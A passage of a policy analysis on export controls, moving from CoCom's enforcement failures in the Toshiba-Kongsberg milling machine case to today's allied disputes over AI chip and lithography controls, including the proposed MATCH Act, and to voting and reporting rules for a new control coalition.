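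This was mainly a case of deception. Neither government had openly defied CoCom, and nobody argued that a nine-axis milling machine was too simple to control. Inspectors' lack of time and training made the deception easier, since a better-prepared inspector might have asked why a manufacturer was exporting a model missing from its own brochures. Wrubel also cites Japanese press reports that MITI officials had advised the company on getting around CoCom's rules. If those reports are accurate, part of the Japanese government helped evade the controls, but the reports are much weaker evidence than the false applications.

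### Other machine tools in the Soviet Union

Norwegian police soon found signs of a much larger trade. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported in October 1987 that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Many had ended up in military plants. The police named the firms only as suspects, so some of these sales may not have been illegal.

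Norwegian police also had trouble getting evidence for their investigation. All the other countries concerned except West Germany ignored Norway's requests for help, and Japan had not let Norwegian police interview several people involved in the Toshiba sale. In Norway, the police found that trade ministry officials had destroyed important documents about the exports. The newspaper does not say why. If the officials were hiding something they had known about, the government was partly at fault, along with the company.

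In *The Return of Export Controls*, Bown (2023) writes that other allied governments then investigated their own companies and found more offences. Because they found these offences only once they looked, the small number of earlier cases is weak evidence of how well companies had been obeying the rules.

### The disputed effect on submarines

American officials said that the Toshiba machines had allowed the Soviet navy to make quieter propellers, making its submarines harder to detect. The Soviet Union had reason to want quieter propellers because its spies in the US Navy, led by John Walker, had revealed that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise.

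Nobody had a reliable way to measure the damage. A Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion to make up for it. King's College London found estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion.

Toshiba's law firm reported that employees installing the machines in the Soviet Union in 1983 had seen similar French machines already there. An American official replied in the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba* that "the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". Both sides had a stake, since Toshiba was trying to avoid a ban on its American sales and the Pentagon had already publicly blamed the company.

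The timing fits the American view that the machines made Soviet submarines quieter, but does not prove it, because Soviet designers were also making progress. American officials also changed their minds about which machines mattered. They first thought the larger, nine-axis machines had made the submarine propellers, but later thought the five-axis machines had, and that the larger ones had made propellers for aircraft carriers. There is good evidence that Toshiba Machine sold all eight machines illegally and that they went to Leningrad, but how much quieter they made Soviet submarines is inferred from the order of events.

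### Punishments and reforms

Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. Bown reports that a Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,000 for sales worth $28 million. MITI imposed a far heavier penalty, barring the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million.

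Suppose a company expects to earn $3 million from an illegal sale and thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught. Any penalty below $30 million leaves the sale worth the risk. A $15,000 fine would deter nobody. A year's ban might have deterred the company if it had expected one, but it had little reason to, because Japan had publicly prosecuted no more than three export control cases in the previous 35 years.

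Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged three Kongsberg officials. Others escaped prosecution because Norwegian law allowed only two years to bring a case and the police missed the deadline. Japan's limit was three years, so it had probably expired for the machines that were in Leningrad by the end of 1983. British officials said they had twenty years to prosecute serious offences. Short limits were a particular weakness because these sales took years to discover.

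The US government could not use its re-export licences against Toshiba or Kongsberg, because the machines contained no American technology. In June 1987 the Senate voted to ban imports from both companies for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that if the United States punished allied companies on its own, other governments might become less willing to take part in CoCom. Large American firms that bought Toshiba parts also lobbied against the ban. The trade law that Reagan signed in August 1988 penalised both companies less severely than the Senate had wanted, and created penalties for foreign companies that broke CoCom's controls in future.

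By then Japan had changed its own law. The 1987 amendments allowed the government to restrict exports for the sake of international peace and security, which removed the problem the court had found in 1969. They covered technology as well as goods, made attempted violations a crime and raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. MITI increased its licensing staff from 40 to 103 and began to require the original sales contract with each application. The contract requirement responded most directly to Toshiba Machine's deception, because a company that misdescribed a machine would now also have to forge a contract.

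The Nomos Corporation counted at least five more prosecutions in Japan in the three years or so after the scandal. More prosecutions can mean more crime or better policing, but one case, over hafnium wire used in nuclear reactors, is encouraging because the police started the investigation themselves and then brought it to MITI. Until then, MITI had usually been the only agency to find violations.

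Norway planned to extend its time limit to ten years, raise penalties, control services and technology, and check companies' internal procedures. It also planned to increase its licensing staff by about half, which would mean three more officials if it had only six.

### From "equal effectiveness" to a common standard

CoCom's members had recognised the problem well before the Toshiba scandal. In January 1982 their ministers called for national controls of "equal effectiveness". But effectiveness is hard to compare, because nobody knows how many illegal sales go undiscovered. A country with no prosecutions may have honest exporters, or it may not be investigating them. The members tightened some of their procedures after the meeting, but Toshiba Machine agreed to its second illegal sale fifteen months later.

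Even experts could be badly misled about how well the controls worked. Early in 1987, shortly before the Toshiba sales became public, the National Academies panel judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" and thought the United States could rely on it much more than it could a few years earlier. The panel may have been right about the trend, but it could not see what companies were hiding from their own governments.

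At Versailles in January 1988, the members struck a broader bargain to shorten the control lists and spend more time and money enforcing what was left (Lachica and Browning, 1988, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). The American plan asked each government to raise penalties, hire more inspectors, share intelligence about suspicious traders and press countries outside CoCom to cooperate. In return, the United States could relax its licensing for trade with allies and other trusted countries, which might eventually remove the need for 46,000 of the 104,000 licences it had issued the year before.

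In this bargain, France and West Germany mainly wanted shorter lists, while the American government needed to convince Congress that CoCom could prevent another violation like Toshiba's (Fleming, *U.S. Turns Focus On COCOM, Allies Seek Fewer Restrictions*, 1988). In Associated Press' *COCOM Officials Meet on Curbing Exports to Eastern Bloc* (1988), some European officials complained that the list restricted outdated equipment but missed newer products, and said that enforcement also had to improve. On the eve of the meeting, France announced that it had broken up a network that illegally exported electronic equipment.

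One half of the bargain was harder to verify than the other. Everyone could see at once whether an item had left the list, but it would take years to find out whether a government had hired good inspectors and let them do their jobs. The members therefore set up a working group on a "common standard level of effective protection". The group defined the elements of a good licensing and enforcement system, reviewed each government's analysis of its own system, and identified where governments needed to improve. In June 1990 the members promised to comply fully with the standard by April 1991.

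The standard was a real improvement on 1982 because governments now had a description of what they were supposed to do. It was best suited to the problem of incapacity, since a government assessing itself can hardly claim to have a law or a licensing office that does not exist. Self-assessment is a poor way to find loose readings of the list, and it cannot reveal a lie that the government itself has believed. The members also insisted that their systems need only be equally effective, not identical, which left room for argument about whether any of them had complied. The Soviet Union broke up eight months after the deadline, so the standard never had a proper test.

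In 1991 the National Academies proposed that inspectors visit selected buyers in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, sometimes without warning. Several members might carry out the visits jointly. The visits could have revealed that a buyer was misusing a machine, and perhaps that the machine did not match its licence. British officials had already objected to such schemes because they thought the checks would have to continue for as long as the equipment lasted and nobody would pay for them.

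### Whether unanimity weakened enforcement

The 1987 National Academies panel wanted to make controls easier to remove, mainly because it expected governments to neglect those that only one member still supported. The 1988 bargain rested on a similar idea. But the panel gave no example of a government neglecting a particular control because another member had blocked its removal.

According to Wrubel, the machines in the Toshiba case belonged to a category that all the members agreed they had to control. As far as the law firm's account shows, Toshiba Machine broke the rules because it wanted the order, not because it thought the embargo pointless. It had already refused one order and then seen a competitor in another CoCom country apparently profit. Weak enforcement in France may therefore have encouraged a crime in Japan. A shorter list of controlled goods would not have removed that temptation,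 because the most valuable machines would have stayed on it.

Many of the other weaknesses were also unrelated to voting. Norway's two-year time limit and Japan's 1969 court ruling equally affected controls that every member supported and controls that only the United States wanted. France's failure to control technical data came from a gap in its own law.

A long list could still weaken enforcement by overloading inspectors, even when their government sincerely supported the controls. If a licensing office has to examine 200 products instead of 100, it has half as much time for each. That is a good reason to shorten the list, but the unanimity rule was only partly responsible for its length. The members cut the list in 1988, and much more deeply in 1990, while keeping the rule.

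A proper test of the panel's argument would compare how strictly governments enforced the controls they had wanted to remove with how strictly they enforced the rest. No such comparison seems to exist, and the figures needed for one would be in national licensing and police files. British officials complained in 1990 about forty years of complicated lists, but they still wanted to keep the unanimity rule because, they said, only consensus gave companies in different countries an equal chance.

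## How allied controls on AI chips are decided today

CoCom's veto over individual sales ended when the committee was dissolved in 1994, and no allied body has such a veto today. The US government alone decides whether Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, may sell them to China. The Dutch government decides whether ASML, the largest maker of lithography machines, may sell China the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. Each government can try to change the other's policy, but neither votes on the other's licences.

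The division is less clear in practice because Washington also claims authority over many foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology, much as it did through re-export licences in the Cold War. In 2026 Congress considered using that claim to control far more of the chipmaking equipment that allies sell to China.

| Decision | Who makes it | Part played by other allies |
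|---|---|---|
| Adding an item to the Wassenaar list | All members, by consensus | Each can block it |
| Licensing an American AI chip | The United States | None, unless Washington consults them |
| Licensing a Dutch or Japanese chipmaking machine | The Netherlands or Japan, sometimes the United States as well | The United States bargains over the policy |
| Licensing the same machine under the proposed MATCH Act | The Netherlands or Japan if it adopts the American policy, otherwise the United States | A fixed period in which to adopt it |

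### Why Wassenaar gives no veto over licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement kept CoCom's consensus rule for its lists but left licensing to each member. If the members listed a lithography machine, ASML would need the Dutch government's permission to export it, and the government could approve every application.

Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and can block new listings. Governments that want to control a new technology have therefore added it to their national lists and negotiated with the few other countries that produce it. Under these national controls, the Netherlands cannot block any export licence that the United States grants.

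### How the equipment controls were aligned

Most advanced chipmaking equipment comes from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, so an agreement among those three covers much of the market. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them to China. American officials then pressed the other two governments to adopt similar restrictions, and in January 2023 the three reached an understanding that they did not publish.

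Each ally applied the controls under its own law. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced *deep ultraviolet immersion* machines, which print circuits by shining ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. The Dutch government had never let ASML sell China its newest generation of machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

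The United States also acted alone in October 2023, when it used its claim of authority over foreign equipment containing American content to restrict two older models of immersion lithography machines that the Netherlands did not control. The Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing in September 2024. That December the United States extended its authority to more foreign-made equipment, but exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had similar controls. Allies that adopted roughly the American policy could therefore keep making their own licensing decisions.

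ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the US government had not substantively updated its controls on chips or equipment since December 2024, and that the Trump administration had considered loosening them. Members of Congress who wanted tighter controls wrote their own bill.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April 2026. It would give allied countries that make key chipmaking equipment 150 days to adopt two kinds of control. They would have to refuse licences to export or service that equipment anywhere in China, except at existing foreign-owned plants. They would also have to refuse a much wider range of goods and services to particular factories, including any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips and everything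 belonging to Huawei.

If a government did not impose the controls, American officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed. The US Commerce Department would then impose them itself on goods leaving that country. It could claim authority over a machine directly, or cut off essential parts that already fall under American law.

The claim would cover a foreign machine with any American content, or with a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Few modern machines lack such a chip. In 1987 the United States could not use its re-export licences against Toshiba, because the milling machines contained no American technology.

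The Senate bill names some equipment to be controlled, including every deep ultraviolet immersion machine. For other equipment it sets a test of foreign availability, which American departments had failed to agree on in 1978. An item stays uncontrolled if China or another "country of concern" can make it at comparable quality and in large enough numbers to meet 75% of those countries' demand. "Comparable" means that a leading chipmaker elsewhere would be just as willing to use the Chinese machine. If Chinese chipmakers want 100 etching machines a year, for example, the machines stay uncontrolled when Chinese suppliers can provide 80 of that quality, but come under control when they can provide only 60.

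This test is clearer than anything CoCom had, but the bill applies it to production on the day the bill becomes law. Officials would review the list every year, but the definition does not require them to remove an item from it if Chinese suppliers have since caught up.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text offered in the Foreign Affairs Committee, is less strict in several ways.

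| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licensing policy for the targeted factories | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

A presumption of denial still allows approval in unusual cases. The expiry date resembles the 1987 proposal for a "sunset" on CoCom's controls, except that the whole law would lapse, not just the items that nobody had defended.

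An ally that rejected a new control under CoCom's unanimity rule kept its companies free to sell, but under the MATCH Act the United States would then apply its own control to those companies. The Dutch government would be choosing whether Dutch or American officials refused ASML's applications. It might prefer to refuse them itself, because both texts allow the United States to lift its controls once an ally has adopted equivalent ones. The United States would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its policy.

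The House text also openly addresses commercial interests, forbidding any use of the extension that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to companies in allied supplier countries. CoCom's critics had looked for such a motive in American objections but rarely found written evidence of it. Equal treatment for American toolmakers is a commercial aim, though a different one from taking ASML's orders.

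### The supporters' case and the Dutch objection

The bill's supporters argue that American firms already follow stricter rules than their competitors. The office of the bill's lead Senate sponsor says allied companies are "backfilling" for American tools that Chinese factories can no longer buy (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). If so, the American controls reduce American companies' sales without depriving China of much, which is the problem CoCom's founders faced in 1949.

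According to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), China has imported hundreds of deep ultraviolet immersion machines from the Netherlands, and these need constant servicing by their Dutch manufacturer. Nobody can recall the machines, but a ban on servicing could make them less productive, and may therefore have a quicker effect than a control on new sales.

Dutch ministers objected mainly to Washington making the decision. On 2 December 2026 Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US bill "extremely unwise", unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) adds that he considered existing agreements enough to address concerns about advanced technology.

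The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said, "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy" (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). Britain put much the same principle on record in CoCom in January 1959, and the American delegate did not dispute it. The MATCH Act would override that principle for any ally that missed the deadline.

The European Commission sided with the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was "no leakage" from Europe's controls. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* reported his remarks in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026). The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said all the EU's instruments remained available but France would not "react impulsively".

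Šefčovič and the bill's supporters may both be right about leakage. The supporters object largely to sales and repairs that Dutch law allows, which better enforcement would not stop. The two sides disagree about how strict the law should be.

ASML has a lot of Chinese revenue at stake. Chen reports that Chinese customers provided 29.1% of its sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and that the company expected a share of about 20% in 2026. Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected the law to end Chinese demand for the company's less advanced machines. A Dutch government would have reason to resist a loss of that size even if it accepted the security argument. Japanese equipment makers such as Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose sales.

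In June the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. Darroch writes that the Dutch government hoped this would persuade Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version of the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July there was a move to add three chip-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the move greatly improved the measures' chances of becoming law.

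Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But within days Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the MATCH Act was too broad, needed changes and might have to wait until 2027. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported his comments on 8 December, when Congress had not yet passed the bill and Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington to lobby against it.

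### The November 2026 rule on AI chips

The United States can write the rules for AI chips without its allies' cooperation. It applies its own law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever they are shipped. A company in Taiwan that manufactures Nvidia's designs therefore has to follow American licensing rules.

The latest of these rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries over the internet without importing them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, now requires a licence to send such chips to any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

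Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of those chips. The rule adds together data centres that operate as one system, so owners cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across several sites. A data centre that was already over the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence or face future restrictions.

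The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with a parent company there, are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions.

Suppose an American cloud company and a Japanese one each want to build identical data centres in Malaysia. The American company can receive its chips without this licence, but the Japanese company has to wait for the US government's approval. If either planned to rent more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese customer, its supplier would need a licence under the other part of the rule.

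One security argument for the difference is that American officials can investigate and punish a company at home more easily than one abroad. But the exemption depends on nationality, so even a Japanese company with an excellent record does not qualify. French officials made a similar complaint in 1979, that American multinationals could sell through subsidiaries while Washington delayed French exports.

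Other governments had no vote on the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Anyone may submit comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The Commerce Department warned that it might impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. The closest Cold War equivalent to this warning was the Battle Act's threat to withdraw aid.

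Allies can still influence such rules by complaining. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The November rule formally repealed most of it, including a new control category for some *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

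### American chip sales to China

While asking allies for restraint, the United States allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits, and in July it told Nvidia it would grant these licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review in January 2026. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that this was still the policy.

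The US government does not seem to have published how many licences it granted or how many chips they covered. Even a full count would not show how many chips reached China, because companies may leave some licences unused, as happened in 1985.

Without such figures, nobody can compare the American share of chip licences with the American share of CoCom exceptions. The comparison would also mean less today, because the United States needed CoCom's agreement for its exceptions but approves Nvidia's sales by itself, and its allies do not submit their sales to a common committee that could count them.

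The United States is selling H200 chips while asking the Dutch to withhold the machines that make them. The Commerce Department drew the same distinction between finished circuits and factories in the Polish dispute of 1972. The H200 sales are therefore not a double standard like the one in the 1978 laser case, when the United States objected to an ally's sale and then proposed almost the same one.

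The distinction between chips and the equipment that makes them is weaker for AI chips than it was for circuits in desk calculators. Both versions of the MATCH Act justify controls on equipment on the grounds that AI and other advanced computing are transforming military affairs. A Chinese laboratory can use an H200 for such computing as soon as it arrives, while a lithography machine contributes only after a chipmaker has learned to make good chips with it.

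The Dutch also have a fair complaint about how older technology is treated. Nvidia's H200 is one generation behind its Blackwell chips, which Washington has kept from China, and immersion machines are one generation behind the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Netherlands has kept from China. The American government considers H200 sales case by case, but the Senate bill would require the Dutch to refuse every sale of an immersion machine, except to existing foreign-owned plants. There may be good security reasons for this, since one machine can print circuits for many thousands of chips. Still, the United States would be keeping the option to approve Nvidia's sales while denying the Dutch the same option for ASML's.

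The administration allowed the H200 sales, while the MATCH Act came from Congress, where many members also want tighter limits on Nvidia. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) lists John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, among its sponsors. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China, which was accurate only if "most advanced" meant Blackwell. Another measure proposed for the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, but according to Faisal it seems not to cover the H200.

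An ally that found this unfair would have fewer ways to respond than the CoCom member that objected to the American laser. The Dutch government can protest about an H200 licence or cooperate less readily on equipment, but it cannot hold up the sale.

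## Design choices for a coalition controlling chips and models

The Dutch government could hold up an H200 sale only if the United States agreed to submit such sales to its allies for review, which it shows no sign of wanting to do. But American specialists have proposed smaller groups in which the main technology-producing countries would agree on controls. Members would have to settle how to change the control list, when to allow an exception, how long a government may take to reply, and who checks enforcement.

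### Proposals for a smaller group

Casey distinguishes three ways for governments to coordinate controls. They can create an institution, like the Wassenaar Arrangement, that almost any state may join if it meets the conditions. They can restrict membership to countries with similar interests, as in CoCom. Or they can cooperate without an institution, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did over chipmaking equipment in 2023.

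Recent proposals mostly favour small groups. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the US Commerce Department, told a congressional commission in 2021 that the core members of Wassenaar could work together informally to agree on new items. The Washington research institute CSIS (2025) argued that the existing regimes were too slow and inflexible. It also warned that there were limits to what the United States could achieve alone, because the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan controlled key points in the supply chain for chips and AI. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (July 2026) called on the United States to rally its partners to keep such equipment from China.

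One reason to start a new regime is that Russia is using its veto in the old ones. According to CNAS (2025), another Washington institute, it has begun blocking the kinds of controls that members used to accept.

A smaller group might have less influence on countries outside it, though. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that many countries outside the existing regimes use the regimes' lists as a reference for their own controls. These countries might not copy a list drawn up by a few rivals of China, so the new group's members would have reason to stay in the existing regimes as well.

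Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. An informal committee like CoCom could probably include it more easily than a treaty organisation could.

### What coordination is worth

The most direct recent estimate comes from *Export Controls and the Economics of National Security* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026), a working paper published in October by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. It combines US control classifications and licensing data with a model of production and trade. In his summary of an earlier version, from March 2025, Limão says that about 44% of American exports fall under some form of control, though only a fraction of them need a formal licence.

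In the model, goods have both civilian and military uses, and industries buy inputs from one another, so a control on one product affects others. Nordqvist (2026), in *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*, explains that the economists start with no special controls on adversaries, then add controls by the United States alone or by several countries together. Coordinated controls reduce the targeted countries' imports of controlled products substantially more than American controls alone do.

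The paper also estimates how much controls raise the cost of exporting. They raised it less for United States exports to members of the multilateral regimes, by the equivalent of 15 to 29 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm). If exporting a controlled product to a member cost 100, exporting it to a comparable non-member would cost about 116 to 134. Nordqvist warns against reading the figure as a tariff rate or a percentage fall in shipments.

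These estimates cover controlled goods in general, so they are not a forecast for AI chips. They also depend on how well the model represents a buyer's ability to find another supplier, which is especially hard to know for a new technology. A fall in imports is only an indirect measure of security, since China might lose many harmless machines and still get the few dangerous ones.

Evidence on semiconductors supports the same conclusion. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, used monthly trade data to examine American controls on sales to China. American chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. The rise is consistent with buyers replacing American suppliers, though some of it may have come from Chinese factories stocking up before other governments imposed their own controls.

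Acting alone was also expensive for the United States during the Cold War. The National Academies concluded in 1991 that the economic harm from American export controls had come almost entirely from controls that the other CoCom members did not share.

All this is a good argument for coordination, but not a guide to achieving it. Comparing a world with a coalition to one without shows what the coalition would be worth once it existed, whatever voting rule its members used.

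### Changing the list

The members could require unanimity, accept a large majority, or leave each government free to ignore the others.

| Rule for adding an item | Governments likely to join | What happens if a main supplier objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Most suppliers, since nobody can impose a control on them | The group adopts no control |
| Qualified majority, such as three-quarters | Those that expect to be on the winning side | The supplier must comply, break the rule or leave |
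| National discretion | Almost any government | The supplier goes on selling |

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan form a group, and five of them vote to stop servicing immersion lithography machines in China while the Netherlands votes against. Under unanimity, the Dutch vote would block the measure. Under national discretion, the other five could stop their own companies from servicing the machines, but ASML's technicians would continue servicing them. Under qualified majority voting, the measure would pass and cover ASML, but only the Dutch government could apply it under Dutch law.

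Whether a country cooperates with the coalition depends on what it could lose by leaving. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a similar choice, in which one country imposes sanctions on a second and wants a third to join. The third joins only if it ends up at least as well off as when the first acts alone. In the study's numerical example, the first country can reduce its target's welfare by at most about 1.45% by itself, and by roughly 2.2% with the third country's help. Over the range of sanctions the study examines, cooperation can leave both partners no worse off than if the first had acted alone. The example concerns trade between whole economies, so its percentages don't measure the effects of lithography controls, but the condition for joining still applies.

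If membership is worth 15 units a year to the Netherlands and it loses 10 from the servicing ban, it has a reason to comply even though it was outvoted. If a second vote brings its losses to 20, it should leave. A majority rule can therefore work for a while and then fail quite suddenly, when one important supplier's total losses exceed the value of its membership.

The other members can make compliance more attractive by increasing the value of membership. One benefit is easier access to American technology, and the gap that Fan and colleagues found between members and non-members suggests that this benefit could be substantial. In a companion paper covering 1965 to 2010, Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) found that countries in the same export-control regimes traded considerably more with each other. The increase was comparable to the effect of a preferential trade agreement, though it varied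 between regimes. Membership may not have caused all of the increase, because countries that were already becoming closer may have been more likely to join.

The alternative is to increase the penalty for leaving, as the MATCH Act would. In the simple calculation, a penalty of 10 for staying out has the same effect as a benefit of 10 for joining, but the two are very different politically. The CoCom members' experience with American aid suggests that a government may not carry out a threat that would also weaken its ally.

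Unanimity is less necessary for some chip controls than it was for CoCom's controls. A Soviet factory that wanted a milling machine needed only one willing seller, whereas a company that wants to make advanced chips needs several kinds of machine, some with parts from more than one country. A government that controls an essential part can therefore stop production even if other governments disagree, at least until China finds a substitute. This also gives Washington less reason to accept a vote, since it may hope to get its way by withholding American parts.

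The most workable rule would probably require the consent of every member that supplies a significant share of an item, plus a majority of the rest. Under this rule, Germany could not block a control on something only the Dutch and Japanese made, and the other five governments could not adopt a control that reduced ASML's revenue without Dutch consent. It would give the strongest vote to the government under most pressure from its own industry, which is a fair objection. But that government issues the licences anyway, and a control it has accepted is more likely to remain in place after a change of minister.

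Removing items from the control list calls for a different rule. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. If that is right, each control is useful only for a limited time, and members should have to renew it. Martín Espejo (2026) adds that each tightening of controls by the United States and its Pax Silica partners has coincided with a new wave of Chinese state support for the same industries. The controls may not have caused the subsidies, since China had wanted its own chip industry for years, but the possibility that they did is a reason to keep the list short.

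The Biden administration also sought strict controls on a small set of technologies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article comparing CoCom with today's controls, recalls that the national security adviser Jake Sullivan called this a "high fence around a small yard". Having controls expire after two or three years unless members renewed them would help keep the list short. But a dispute over something else could block renewal for a scarce and dangerous item, so the rule could let any main supplier extend a control once, for a year, while negotiations continue.

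### One test for every member's exceptions

A new coalition could keep CoCom's unanimity rule for exceptions, require two or three objections to block a sale, or only ask members to notify each other of sales. It could also agree on a quantity in advance and let member governments approve sales up to that limit.

Whatever the voting rule, the members would need to judge every proposed sale by the same test. Otherwise, a government can object to an ally's sale and then propose almost the same sale itself, as the United States did with the laser for the Zil factory. Each government would have to answer the same written questions whether the exporter was its own or a foreign competitor: what the product can do, who will use it, whether the buyer could get it elsewhere, and how much of it the buyer already has.

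The questions are useful only if members agree on what they are trying to prevent. Wolf has argued that effective export controls require a coherent statement of current national security objectives. For example, selling chips to a Chinese hospital may be harmless if the aim is to slow China's military, but those chips count as much as any others if the aim is to limit China's total computing power.

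American policy on export controls is hard to predict. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes Washington as choosing between bargaining with China over controls and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely. An ally that blocks a sale by one of its own companies will want assurance that the United States is not about to trade away the same control.

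The United States has the least reason to accept a common test. It can now approve H200 sales by itself, and submitting them to a committee would give the Dutch and Japanese a say while the United States got nothing in return. It would probably agree only if it got something it could not easily get on its own, such as lasting cooperation on servicing machines already in China. If it still refused, the members could apply the test without a veto. Each government would publish its answers for its own sales, and the others could compare them.

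Chips are well suited to exceptions limited by quantity. According to *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, the American rules of January 2026 cap total sales of the permitted chips to China at 50% of the equivalent volume sold in the United States. Unlike case-by-case approval, this limits the total. But the cap rises with American demand, so it would double if American sales doubled, even if the risk had not changed. And if three countries each adopted such a cap, a Chinese buyer could buy under all three. A coalition would therefore need one shared limit, preferably in units of computing power.

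A new group could publish totals every six months for each member's requests, approvals, refusals, withdrawals and pending cases, with their value. These totals, which CoCom never published, would show whether members were keeping to what they had agreed. They need to include withdrawals because some are effectively refusals.

Companies would complain that competitors could learn from the totals, especially in markets with only one or two sellers. For lithography, the Dutch total would more or less be ASML's order book. But investors already know roughly how much of ASML's revenue comes from China, and a six-month delay would protect negotiations still in progress. The further loss of secrecy seems a small problem compared with decades of argument about who was getting special treatment.

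### Deadlines and silence

In the first half of 1977, American officials missed both CoCom's 18-day deadline and the two-week extension on 130 of the 202 requests from other members.

If every request had passed automatically when the two-week extension ended, and the Americans had worked at the same speed, those 130 sales, or 64%, would have passed without an American decision. Other members could still have objected, but they almost never stopped a sale that the United States would have allowed.

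Most of the 130 were probably harmless. The United States objected to 30 of the roughly 670 requests that other members made in 1977, or 4.5%. At that rate, it would have refused about six of the 130. But difficult cases took longer. If all that year's objections fell on late requests, and the same share of requests was late all year, the estimate rises to about nine. Counting every request that the allies withdrew in 1977 as a sale the United States would have stopped raises it to about 21, which is surely too high.

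The rule's value depends on how much harm those few sales could do. Suppose deciding a harmless sale on time is worth 1 unit to the exporter, and each sale the United States would have refused does 20 units of harm.

| Sales the United States would have refused | Harmless sales | Gain from speed | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
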